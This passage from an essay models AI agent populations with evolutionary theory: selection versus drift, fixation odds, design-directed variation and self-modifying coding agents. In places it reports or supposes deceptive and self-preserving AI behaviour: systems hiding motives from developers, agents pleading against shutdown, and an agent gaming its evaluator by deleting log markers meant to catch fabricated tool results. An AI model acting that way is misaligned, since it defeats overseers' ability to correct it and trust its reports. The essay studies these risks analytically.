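A capable AI system might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. For selection to explain selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, over many generations, without the developers noticing and correcting it. They don't deny that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

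Some biologists would reject human control as a criterion for domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose through a variety of relationships with humans, not only human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. If so, calling AI systems domesticated doesn't establish who controls their reproduction, which has to be checked separately for each population.

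Domestication can also end. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic plants and animals return to the wild, notes that many have managed it even though domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, competed for computing power and money, and had a source of variation. But they think that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

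The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* is stricter, claiming that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. That may be true of replacing humanity, but selection doesn't require so much independence. Biological viruses can't reproduce without the machinery of a cell, yet they evolve very quickly. AI agents could likewise depend on people to run the data centres and still compete over how many copies those people run.

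### Thousands of rounds or millions?

Boudry returned to the subject in 2026, after Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning about evolvable AI. His commentary in the same journal, *Domesticated, not feral*, condensed a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He called Müller and colleagues' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated", in a sentence they quote in their reply.

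In the longer essay, Boudry also argues that AI systems are less likely to converge on one dangerous type when many people select for different things, just as dog breeders produced many different breeds. This is plausible for traits users disagree about, but less so for a trait like being hard to remove, which could help a system spread no matter what its users wanted from it.

Boudry expects AI systems to go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He doubts that this would be the end of the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe. But he and Friederich say that most computer viruses don't mutate. Although he notes that some do alter their code, the record is mostly about programs that people rewrote by hand, so it is weak evidence about programs that evolve.

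Boudry has given different estimates of how much selection it would take to produce a drive for self-preservation. In 2025, he and Friederich wrote of "many generations". His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that such a drive has to be programmed directly or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". By July 2026, his *What Does AI Want?* described it as emerging "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". The last two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, and he gives no source or calculation for either.

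Whether that factor matters depends on the generation time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) puts today's rate at 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. With 25-year human generations, a thousand AI generations would take 200 to 1,000 years and a million would take at least 200,000 years, either of which would be reassuring. But at the 42 minutes per generation implied by Hendrycks's lower figure, a thousand generations would take about a month and a million would take about 80 years.

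In Yudkowsky's biological example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. If each improvement had to wait for the previous one to spread, a million generations would allow about 1,300 improvements of that size, and 5,000 generations would allow six. The number of generations needed to evolve a survival drive therefore depends on how many improvements it requires, how large they are and whether several can spread at once. Boudry doesn't estimate any of these, and I don't see how anyone could do so with much confidence at present.

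His figure also assumes that blind selection builds the drive from nothing. In his essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry says he had always assumed that natural selection was the only, or at least the most plausible, way to get selfishness. But language models learn from text by people who want to stay alive, and they can imitate that desire. Boudry calls the result a mere appearance, like a chatbot's declaration of love.

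Boudry may be right about what is going on inside the model, but selection acts on what a system does. He himself mentions moths that deceive predators with their wing patterns without knowing it. Suppose some agents plead not to be switched off, operators therefore keep them running longer and copy them more, and the copies plead too. Pleading will spread whether or not any of the agents wants to survive. Selection would be working on a variant that already exists, as with Bostrom's broken circuit, and wouldn't need millions of rounds.

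Boudry's better reply is that AI companies retrain models that misbehave, so behaviour such as deception reduces a model's chances of having successors. The selection coefficient would then be negative, and more rounds of selection would make the behaviour rarer. This argument applies only to behaviour that the companies detect in copies they still control.

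## The case that design, not blind variation, sets the pace

Boudry's estimates of thousands or millions of generations apply to blind selection. If developers, or the AI systems themselves, design most of the changes, the classical conditions still describe selection, but they no longer determine how fast a population changes. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has expressed this idea mathematically, as have Lo and Zhao (2026) in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

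Only lasting changes can affect descendants. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes improvements that a system makes within one episode and then loses, updates it carries into later interactions, and changes to the procedure that produces future updates.

### A one-way tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so biologists can model evolution as random movement among a fixed set of types. Harris instead uses an infinite tree of programs and their possible successors, in which no branch leads back to an earlier program. He considers such a return practically impossible because the number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

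In this breeder scenario, variation is directed, and a program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. They may base this allocation on how well the program does some job or on their own judgement of it.

Fitness need not rise in such a population. Suppose every program can propose only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its designer. At any given time there is only one kind of program, so selection has no variation to act on, and fitness falls in every generation. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is negative. Fisher's theorem, which Hendrycks cites, doesn't rule this out, because in Harris's derivation average fitness is certain to rise only if there is no mutation.

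Immediate fitness is also a poor guide to which programs will have descendants in the long run. For that, Harris defines the lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the number of descendants that program n has after s generations, its lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation over the long run. For example, program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has three descendants and B has one. After four generations, A still has three and B has eight. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's lineage takes over even though A was three times as fit.

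A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, since the parent's lineage includes the program's own. Many programs have a lower exponent than their parent. The descendants of these programs may be numerous for a while but eventually become a negligible share of the population. Harris calls this "winnowing".

Something similar happens in coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier methods that favour agents with high benchmark scores as parents. The correlation between an agent's score and the best result among its descendants was only 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score explained at most about 20% of the variation in how well its descendants did. An estimate based on the agent's whole family correlated better, at 0.51 to 0.87. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes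 a system that uses the family score because a useful change to an agent may not improve its benchmark results immediately.

When Wang and colleagues used the family score to choose parents, their best agent solved 34 of 60 programming tasks (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Because this difference is so small, the correlations are better evidence than the final scores. But the correlations are about benchmark results, not how many descendants an agent leaves.

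### Locked copies

Each program can guard against decline by proposing itself as a possible successor. Suppose every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a descendant as fit as itself or fitter, and let f* be the highest fitness any descendant of the first program can reach. Harris proves that the population's long-run average fitness (a geometric mean over generations) then can't fall below ηf*. With f* = 10 and η = 0.1, the floor is 1. This guarantee is weak, and average fitness can keep rising and falling above the floor.

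The floor is low because the copies can go wrong too. A program with a fitness of 10 has ten offspring, of which one is as good as its parent. The same happens in each later generation, so the good line never grows. Harris therefore introduces the locked copy, which designs nothing and only reproduces itself exactly. All ten of its offspring are as good as their parent, so its line multiplies tenfold in every generation.

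His main theorem is that average fitness converges on f* if fitness is bounded and every program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. The proof compares growth rates. With the same numbers, take any threshold between 9 and 10, such as 9.5:

- Some reachable program has a fitness above 9.5, and its locked copies multiply by more than 9.5 per generation.
- Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less can't keep up with them.
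- Fitter programs that aren't locked lose at least 10% of their offspring to locked lines, so the rest of their offspring multiply by at most 9.

The locked copies above the threshold therefore take over. Since the threshold can be as close to 10 as one likes, average fitness must approach 10.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. Harris also tracks expected shares, which amounts to assuming an infinite population. Suppose the best program is 50 design steps away, each step has a 10% chance of going the right way, and no step is useful until the last. In the model, the best program appears with a share of about 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then multiplies, but in a real population of a million programs it would almost certainly never appear.

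The theorem also implies that locked copies, which design nothing, eventually make up almost the whole population. In an infinite population, the shrinking minority of designers can keep exploring forever, but a finite population could lose its last designer and stop improving well short of f*.

The closest existing parallel is the archive in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which kept every agent that could still edit code and gave each some chance of becoming a parent later. Across 80 self-modifications, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent's lineage included two steps at which the score fell. In a comparison run without the archive, the system always built on its latest working version, and a bad change made later gains harder.

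This supports the idea that old versions are worth keeping when design can go wrong. But the population was small, and Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language models fixed, so only the code around them evolved.

Locking works less well if fitness has no upper limit. Each breakthrough can then be so much fitter than the older locked copies that its offspring vastly outnumber them, and most of those offspring can be failures. In an example from Harris, with η = 0.1, nearly 90% of the population could be programs that leave no descendants, even while average fitness grows without limit.

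The theorem also treats each program's fitness as fixed. If customers start wanting something else, a locked copy can lose fitness without changing.

### Three routes to a new behaviour

Harris proves where a population ends up but not how quickly it gets there. Lo and Zhao calculate speeds for a much simpler problem. In every generation, the environment rewards one of two actions, the same one for every agent. Agents that took that action leave a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none. Agents inherit f, the probability of taking the first action.

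If the environment rewards the first action in a certain proportion of generations, a lineage grows fastest when the same proportion of its members take that action. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an environment that rewards the first action 80% of the time. An agent that always takes the first action succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such agents dies out the first time the environment rewards the second action. A lineage that splits 80 to 20 always has survivors, although each member succeeds only 68% of the time.

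Lo and Zhao measure how badly a population fits its environment by the growth it gives up, which they call growth regret:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here f is the population's average and the logarithms are natural. They then suppose that p changes permanently, and that a small minority already has the new best value of f while everyone else still has the old one. Δ is both the majority's regret at that point and the minority's advantage in growth per generation. When Δ is small, it is almost the same as the selection coefficient s.

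The population can adapt by three routes, and selection between the minority and the majority operates in all of them. Under Darwinian evolution nobody's behaviour changes, so the population adapts only as the minority outgrows the majority. In the long run, regret shrinks at a rate of 2Δ per generation. (The 2 is there because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behaviour.)

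Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the majority also learn, and their copies inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, and regret shrinks at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ).

Agent-directed evolution adds a search before learning. The agent generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ, and an external evaluator picks the best one. The rate becomes −2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ), where Gₙ(ρ) is the average gain from the best variant, on a logarithmic scale. On the easiest problems, a single variant can close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), and Gₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

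The size of the minority matters only on the Darwinian route. If nobody can learn, the minority's descendants have to replace everyone else's, and a minority with starting share q₀ needs about log(1/q₀)/Δ generations to become common. If q₀ is zero, the population never adapts, because Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation. On the other two routes, the majority changes its own behaviour without needing the minority, so the expected time stays within a fixed limit however rare the minority is.

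### A worked example

Suppose the first action used to succeed in 50% of generations and now succeeds in 60%. Then Δ = 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. The minority gains 20% relative to the majority when the first action succeeds and loses 20% when the second does. Because the first succeeds more often, the minority gains about 2% per generation in the long run.

The estimates in the table keep only the largest term in each formula. They are based on a minority that starts at one in a million, learning that closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a search that covers five variants on the easiest kind of problem.

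| Route | Long-run rate | Leading-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ ≈ 0.040 | About 690 generations for the variant to become common |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(0.9) ≈ 0.21 | About 22 generations to cut regret by 99% |
| Agent-directed | 0.21 + 2 × 2.28 ≈ 4.8 | About 1 generation to cut regret by 99% |

For a like-for-like comparison, the Darwinian route needs an average of about 800 generations to cut regret by 99%, made up of the first 690 and roughly 110 more. Random variation in the environment could easily raise or lower the 690 by 260. The agent-directed figure is slightly too low because generations come in whole numbers, and the true average is about 1.6.

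Simulations suggest that such estimates are good enough for comparing the routes. Lo and Zhao simulated a harder problem with a larger change, from 40% to 60%, a minority of one in ten thousand, and only one variant per search. Cutting regret by 99% took 145, 22 and 6.2 generations, compared with estimates of 142, 22 and 5.6.

### How much of the speed comes from selection

In the Lamarckian case, selection accounts for very little of the change. As the majority learns, it becomes more like the minority, and the difference that selection acts on disappears. In the worked example, the minority's advantage starts at 2% and shrinks by about a fifth every generation. Over the whole process, the minority's share of the population typically rises from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. By the end, the population has adapted almost completely, and nearly all of the change falls under the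 transmission term of the Price equation.

Learning can slow a population down, because slow learners improve just enough to avoid being replaced by agents that already behave correctly. Lo and Zhao show that the Lamarckian route has the higher long-run rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 2% in the worked example. In their simulations, learning that closed 1% of the gap per generation took 223 generations to cut regret by 99%, while selection without learning took 145.

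The search step involves selection, since the evaluator keeps one variant and discards the rest. But a search with a single variant, where there is no selection, already contributes 1 of the 2.28 in the table. Choosing the best of five adds the other 1.28. A single variant contributes this much because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is random. That may be reasonable for an engineer fixing a known fault, but it leaves out the main difficulty of blind variation, that most changes don't help.

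Search also helps less on harder problems. If no variant can close more than 5% of the gap, even an unlimited number of variants would only reduce the 22 generations to about 15. When variants cost money, it is therefore best to generate fewer of them for hard problems than for easy ones. With λ = 0.1 and each variant adding 5% to the basic cost of a generation, Lo and Zhao find that the cheapest number is nine when ρ is 1, three when it is 0.2 and none when it is 0.005.

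Their example of search with little regard to cost is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked in parallel, shared intermediate findings and reached a solution in about 88 hours. This shows how powerful search can be, but the agents passed on partial results, so any lineages were of ideas rather than of agents.

These speeds are per generation, and generations may differ greatly in length. If a Darwinian generation takes 42 minutes, as in Hendrycks's slower case, 800 of them take 23 days. If inherited learning requires a month of retraining per generation, 22 generations take almost two years. Design sets the pace only if designing and testing a successor is quick enough to offset the speed of copying.

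Both models also leave out much of what AI developers do. In the tree, every program has exactly one parent, and Harris acknowledges that this rules out merging code, reusing parts of earlier systems and communication between AIs. Research systems already break the one-parent rule. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, presents coding agents that modify themselves using evidence from several lineages' attempts at the same task.

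Lo and Zhao hold the effectiveness of learning and search fixed across generations. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can modify the improvement procedure itself. If such modifications work, adaptation could keep accelerating, and Lo and Zhao's fixed rates would then be too low.

The assumption that all agents succeed or fail together is less realistic for a million agents serving different customers. Brennan and colleagues note that the best behaviour can change without this assumption. If each agent's luck were independent, always taking the first action would be best for the lineage as well as the individual. In the worked example, the minority would have a 4% advantage over the majority instead of 2%, and would become common in about half as many generations. The gap between the Darwinian route and the others would still be large.

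### Faster towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao prove that when an evaluator is wrong about which behaviour is best, search and learning approach the wrong target as quickly as they would have approached the right one. More variants speed this up, and the results still look good by the evaluator's measure.

In the worked example, suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the best value is 0.6. Agents searching over five variants get close to 0.55 within a generation or two. Their true regret falls by about 75% and stays at that level. If the target is 0.4 instead, the agents move away from the best value just as fast, and their regret ends up at four times its starting level.

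Selection can eventually repair the damage if a lineage with the right behaviour still exists, but it acts slowly when the error is small. A correct lineage that starts at one in a million needs about 2,700 generations to become common when the target is 0.55, compared with about 170 when the target is 0.4.

This repair also assumes that real outcomes decide who reproduces, which may not hold for AI. Lo and Zhao use the flawed evaluator only to guide search and learning. If a company used one flawed benchmark both to improve its agents and to decide which of them to copy, selection as well as learning would favour the wrong behaviour.

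In one case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluator was flawed. It relied on markers in an agent's logs to detect whether the agent had made up the results of using a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Inherited learning can also undo good behaviour. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent learns from human rewards to respect a rule, then gradually unlearns it when later training rewards only finishing the task. The more thoroughly the agent learned the rule, the more of this later training is needed to reverse it, but an agent with limited memory is more vulnerable to losing it.

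Harris reaches a similar conclusion about deception. He supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge it, and that programs inherit the two independently. Under the conditions of his theorem, both rise to their highest reachable values. Without that independence, deceptive programs might be worse at designing successors and lose out.

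As a remedy, he suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as the agent that removed the log markers did, but he expects less selection for deceiving people.

Even a perfect measure of fitness might not ensure safety. Average fitness can approach its maximum while the remaining designers still occasionally produce a very bad program. Harris points out that a high average offers little protection if one such program could cause a catastrophe.

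## How many independent lineages selection needs to outweigh chance

Harris's theorem assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, the best program can disappear by chance and a worse one can take over. Selection usually decides the outcome when the effective population size multiplied by the selection coefficient (Ne × s) is well above 1, and chance, or drift, usually decides it when this product is well below 1.

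### Where the rule comes from

Selection changes a variant's share in the same direction every generation, so its effect grows in proportion to time. Drift changes the share in random directions that partly cancel, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of time. Selection would therefore always outweigh drift if two competing variants both survived long enough, but drift can eliminate one of them first, which ends selection between them.

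Suppose half of an idealised population of N agents carry a variant. Selection raises its share by about s/4 per generation, while drift typically moves it by √(1/(4N)). After t generations the two effects are about st/4 and √(t/(4N)), which are equal when t = 4/(Ns²). Drift alone would eliminate one of the two variants after about 1.4N generations on average. With s = 0.03 and 100 agents, the effect of selection matches that of drift after about 44 generations, well before drift alone would eliminate a variant at about 139. With ten agents, selection would need about 444 generations to match drift, but drift alone would eliminate a variant after about 14. The two times are equal when Ns is about 1.7, so the rule of thumb is only a rough guide when Ns is near 1.

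Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a formula for the odds. Let u(p) be the probability that a variant with share p eventually reaches fixation. One generation later the share will have changed a little, but the average of u over all the possible new shares must still equal u(p). Selection changes the share by sp(1 − p) on average, and drift gives the change a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For small changes, the requirement then becomes

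u″(p) = −2Ns u′(p)

A variant with a share of 0 can't reach fixation and one with a share of 1 already has, so the solution is

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

A new variant that starts in one individual has p = 1/N, which gives

u = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura wrote this result for organisms with two copies of each gene, but he noted that the derivation also covers organisms with one copy and asexual reproduction, which more closely matches copied files. The version here assumes that the effective population size equals the actual population size (Ne = N). The table gives the probability of fixation for a single new variant.

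| N | Ns for a 1% advantage | 1% advantage | No advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.001 | About 4 in 100 billion |

Among ten agents, a useful variant does hardly better than a harmful one. With 100 agents, the advantage roughly doubles a variant's chances, and with 1,000 it multiplies them by 20. Slightly harmful variants can accumulate in small populations because selection is too weak to remove them. The last column shows this effect, which is the basis of the nearly neutral theory that the geneticist Tomoko Ohta developed in the 1970s.

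Even among 1,000 agents, 98% of new variants with a 1% advantage die out. In a large population, a new variant's chance of survival is only about 2s, where s is its advantage. This gives the 6% chance for a 3% advantage in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Variants are most likely to die out early, while they have few copies. By the same formula, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 63% chance of survival once it has 50 copies and a 98% chance once it has 200. A mutation in bacteria starts with one copy, but a company can launch 200 copies of a new agent at once. If those copies then reproduce independently, the variant has skipped the stage at which most useful mutations disappear.

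Having many carriers doesn't protect a variant from chance if its advantage fluctuates for all of them at once. In an example from Kimura, the variance of the advantage is ten times its mean. If the mean is 1%, the advantage typically varies by about 32 percentage points from one generation to the next. A variant that starts at 1% of a very large population then has only about a 3% chance of taking over, although a steady 1% advantage would make this almost certain. Such shared fluctuations could be common among AI agents, since a change in prices or in what customers want affects every copy of a model at once.

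### Why the effective population is smaller than the head count

Agents that share weights are often kept or retired together. Suppose a company runs 200,000 instances of each of five models, and retires a whole model when its results disappoint. One unlucky month can remove all 200,000 instances of a model, so the mix of models drifts roughly as it would in a population of five. If each instance's own results decided how many copies of its weights ran next, the million instances would count separately, even though only five variants exist.

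Ne also falls when a few parents produce most of the offspring. In the idealised population, agents average one offspring each, with a variance of about 1. If luck raises the variance to V, Ne is roughly N/V. Reproduction on Hugging Face is very uneven. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between fine-tuned models and their parents, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tuned siblings. Two of these fine-tuned models picked at random therefore share a parent about 0.66% of the time, as they would if about 150 parents had each produced the same number of models. This isn't an estimate of Ne, because the models date from different years and some parents are popular for good reasons, but it shows that the number of models can greatly overstate Ne.

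Crashes in numbers have a lasting effect on the effective population size (Ne). Over several generations, Ne is the harmonic mean of the population's sizes, so the smallest sizes affect it most. For example, nine generations of 1,000 agents and one of ten give an Ne of 10/(9/1,000 + 1/10), or about 92.

Suppose that in each generation 20 of 1,000 agents, picked almost at random, leave 50 copies each and the rest leave none. The average number of offspring is 1 and the variance is 49, so Ne is about 20. A new variant still starts with a share of 1/1,000, but the N in Kimura's exponents becomes 20. A variant with a 1% advantage then has a 0.0012 chance of fixation, compared with 0.0010 for a variant with no advantage. If all 1,000 agents reproduced on nearly equal terms, the advantageous variant's chance would be 0.020.

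Selection itself can cause this kind of concentration. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models a population of 100,000 in which reproduction depends on inherited quality plus noise. It measures effective population size (Ne) by the number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two random members, and predicts an Ne far below 100,000.

Something similar would happen to a company that copied only its very best agents. Suppose the company ranks 1,000 agents on a benchmark, the scores follow a bell curve and are mostly luck, and some variant raises the score by a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the company makes two copies of each of the top 500, the variant's selection coefficient (s) is about 0.8% and Ne is about 1,000, so Ne × s is about 8. If it makes 50 copies of each of the top 20, s rises to about 2.4% but Ne falls to about 20, so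 Ne × s drops to about 0.5.

### The threshold depends on the trait

The population size needed for selection to outweigh chance differs between traits. The next table gives the chance, from Kimura's formula, that a variant spreads to the whole population when half carry it at the start.

| Advantage | Ne = 20 | Ne = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 50.5% | 73% |

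With an effective population size (Ne) of 20, selection will usually spread a habit that gets agents copied 10% more often. But a value that gets them copied only 0.1% more often, such as slightly greater honesty with customers, will spread or disappear essentially by chance. In a population of 100, the size used in one experiment with self-copying language-model agents, selection can't reliably favor traits with an advantage of 1% or less, even if Ne equals the actual number of agents.

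The population needed for selection to outweigh chance depends on the size of the advantage, so fixed thresholds are unreliable. A population of 100 is ample for a 10% advantage, but 10,000 is too few for an advantage of 0.001%. *Counter-Arguments* (2026), a set of project notes on objections to an evolutionary analogy for AI agents, warns that drift dominates in populations below about 10,000 and that agent systems typically have only three to ten configurations. The warning is sound for a handful of configurations that differ slightly, but 10,000 is not a general threshold.

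A good remedy suggested in the notes is to collect many results for each variant instead of adding variants. Suppose one agent succeeds at 50% of tasks and another at 51%. A breeder who tests each on 100 tasks and keeps the one with the better score will pick the better agent about 56% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, this rises to 92%. With enough testing, luck plays little part in which agent gets copied, so a breeder can select effectively between just two agents. Nobody arranges such a test in an ecosystem, but an agent that does thousands of jobs before anyone copies it has been through something similar.

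### Drift in groups of language models

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, observed the crossover from drift to selection in groups of GPT-4o agents. Agents met in random pairs, where one named an object "Dog" or "Cat" and the other remembered the label. They got no reward for either choice. With eight agents, the outcome varied widely between runs. With 800, a weak bias towards "Cat" made that label win consistently. The agents didn't reproduce, so the competing units were the labels, which spread from one agent's memory to another's.

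In Tanaka's model, if both labels start equally common, the favoured one wins with a probability of about

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

Here h is the bias, m is the number of labels in each message, and α is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. This is Kimura's formula for a variant that starts at a frequency of one half, with mh/α in place of s. If each message has one label and listeners adopt it completely (α = 1), a bias of 1% starts to outweigh chance at about 100 agents. If they move only a fifth of the way, about 20 agents are enough, because each agent's belief averages over more messages.

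Tanaka also tested groups of 2 to 32 agents with three meaningless labels, using both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. As group size increased, the initial push from drift shrank at close to the predicted rate. The tests are good evidence that chance and bias trade off in this way for conventions in groups where any agent can meet any other. They don't measure how strongly real deployments favour one kind of agent over another.

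Questioning a single agent does not reveal the direction of selection. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups above a critical size follow deterministic predictions, but that interaction can introduce biases the individual models lack or override those they have. The outcome in a large group is therefore more predictable, but it may still differ from what the members would have chosen alone.

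Drift also occurs when developers train a model on text from an earlier one. The simplest model in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) consists only of word frequencies. Retraining it on a finite sample of its own output is mathematically identical to reproduction in an idealised population, with the words in the sample as the individuals. A word with frequency p is missing from a sample of M words with probability (1 − p)^M, so a word that makes up one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, the missing word is lost permanently.

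Fresh human data can replace what drift removes, much as immigrants bring lost variants back to an island. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that this effect depends on the number of real examples added per generation, not their share of the training set. In a simplified model of inheritance, ten real examples per generation preserve about 95% of the original diversity, whether the rest of the set contains 200 examples or two million. Rare items need many more, since a developer has to add about 10,000 real examples per generation to see a one-in-10,000 item about once. A single line of models can therefore drift quickly or slowly depending on its training data, however many instances are running.

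### Waiting for a useful variant

Selection can't favour a variant that doesn't exist yet. Many models of evolution multiply the rate at which new variants arise by the probability that each reaches fixation, an approach whose history McCandlish and Stoltzfus, in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, review. If a fraction U of all offspring carry a new beneficial change, a population of N produces NU of them per generation. Each succeeds with a probability of about 2s when Ne = N and Ns is large, so the average wait for one that will succeed is

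1/(2NUs) generations

In a population of 1,000 agents, if one in every 100,000 offspring has a beneficial change with a 1% advantage, the wait is 5,000 generations. If Ne is only 20, as in the earlier case, the wait is about 82,000 generations. A change with no advantage, arising at the same rate, would take 100,000 generations, so selection has hardly shortened the wait.

With a million agents and Ne = N, the wait falls to five generations. But a variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,400 generations to become common, and in that time about 280 other improvements would also survive the early risk of being lost by chance. If reproduction is asexual, improvements that arise in different lineages can't combine in one descendant, so the lineages compete and all but one eventually die out. Geneticists call this clonal interference, and Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski published the standard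 analysis in 1998. Improvements spread one at a time only if 2NU ln N is well below 1. In these examples it is 0.14 for 1,000 agents and about 280 for a million. Once interference is strong, adding agents speeds up adaptation much less than proportionally.

In one experiment, Levy, Blundell and colleagues tracked 500,000 yeast lineages at once. Many carried beneficial mutations, but most of these never rose above extremely low frequencies.

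Interference also affects traits that have little influence on reproduction. When agents copy whole weight files or prompts, everything in the file spreads together. Suppose a change that gets agents copied 10% more often happens to arise in an agent that is slightly less honest than the rest, and its dishonesty gets it copied 0.1% less often. That agent still has a net advantage of about 9.9%, so its dishonesty spreads too. A larger population doesn't remove the role of chance here unless a similar improvement also arises in an honest agent.

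Merging models could help by combining improvements from two lineages in one descendant, as sex does in animals and plants. Gilestro merged three small specialist models, and the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly across their three kinds of task, against 59% for the best specialist. But repeated merging can do damage. In a second experiment, three lineages each learned six skills over six generations. Those that had to merge with another lineage every generation ended at 27% accuracy, while those that never merged reached about 80%. Lineages that could refuse a merge did about as well as those that never merged, but no better. Merges were most harmful between parents that had learned conflicting conventions, such as answering "yes" or "no" where the other model answered "1" or "2".

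Laufer and colleagues report that merges are much rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model. Most lineages there are still asexual and so open to interference, but developers also copy ideas and training data from one another, and a family tree of weights doesn't record that copying.

### Whether directed variation needs fewer lineages

These waiting times assume that useful changes are rare. A developer who diagnoses a fault before trying to fix it might succeed once in ten attempts instead of once in 100,000. In a population of ten agents, with improvements worth 10% each, that would cut the average wait for an improvement that spreads through the population from about 48,000 generations to about five. If the developer then gives the fix to every agent, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian route, it can't be lost by chance while few agents have it.

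Gilestro's six-skill experiment supports this objection. A single model that learned all six skills reached 80%, the same as the best of three lineages. Replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after every generation raised the final average only slightly, from 79.6% to 80.4%. Since every lineage was going to learn every skill, selection between them could add very little.

Licences are one example of the directed changes in Hugging Face models' descriptions. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found a change of licence in 15%. They could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order that accounted for 84% of the changes between them, whereas random changes would have fitted any order only about half the time. (They call these trends "drifts", but in population genetics drift has no preferred direction.)

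Directed variation can stop producing new variants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter short programs for steering an agent around a grid. Each chain contained 300 successive changes, and the researchers accepted every valid one, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the chain had already visited, so each of those chains produced at most about 20 different structures. Conventional random mutation showed no comparable convergence.

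If a thousand lineages rely on the same language model for their changes, they may try far fewer than a thousand different things, and the N in the waiting-time formula would then overstate the supply of distinct changes. The experiment used a very small programming language and, for the main tests, a lightweight model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). Stronger models might produce more varied changes, as could an archive of varied programs like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

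A more serious limit is that developers direct only the traits they are trying to change. A fine-tuning run that improves an agent's coding may also make it slightly more or less honest, and nobody chose that side effect for its influence on reproduction. Suppose a laboratory builds five candidates from its current model, releases one, and builds the next five from that. If a side effect appears in only one candidate and doesn't affect the choice, it has a 20% chance of being in the release. If it makes that candidate 10% more likely to be chosen than each of the others, the chance rises only to about 22%.

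## How faithfully traits must be copied

Choosing one model over another has a lasting effect only if later models inherit the traits that distinguished it. If each generation keeps a fraction r of its parents' difference from the average, r^t of the original difference remains after t generations. When r is 0.9, 35% remains after ten generations and almost nothing after a hundred.

### How long a resemblance lasts

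The value of r needed for selection depends on how long a useful trait takes to spread. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. The table shows how much of a difference would remain after that many generations without further selection.

| Share kept per generation (r) | Generations to lose half | Left after 10 | Left after 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | Nothing measurable |
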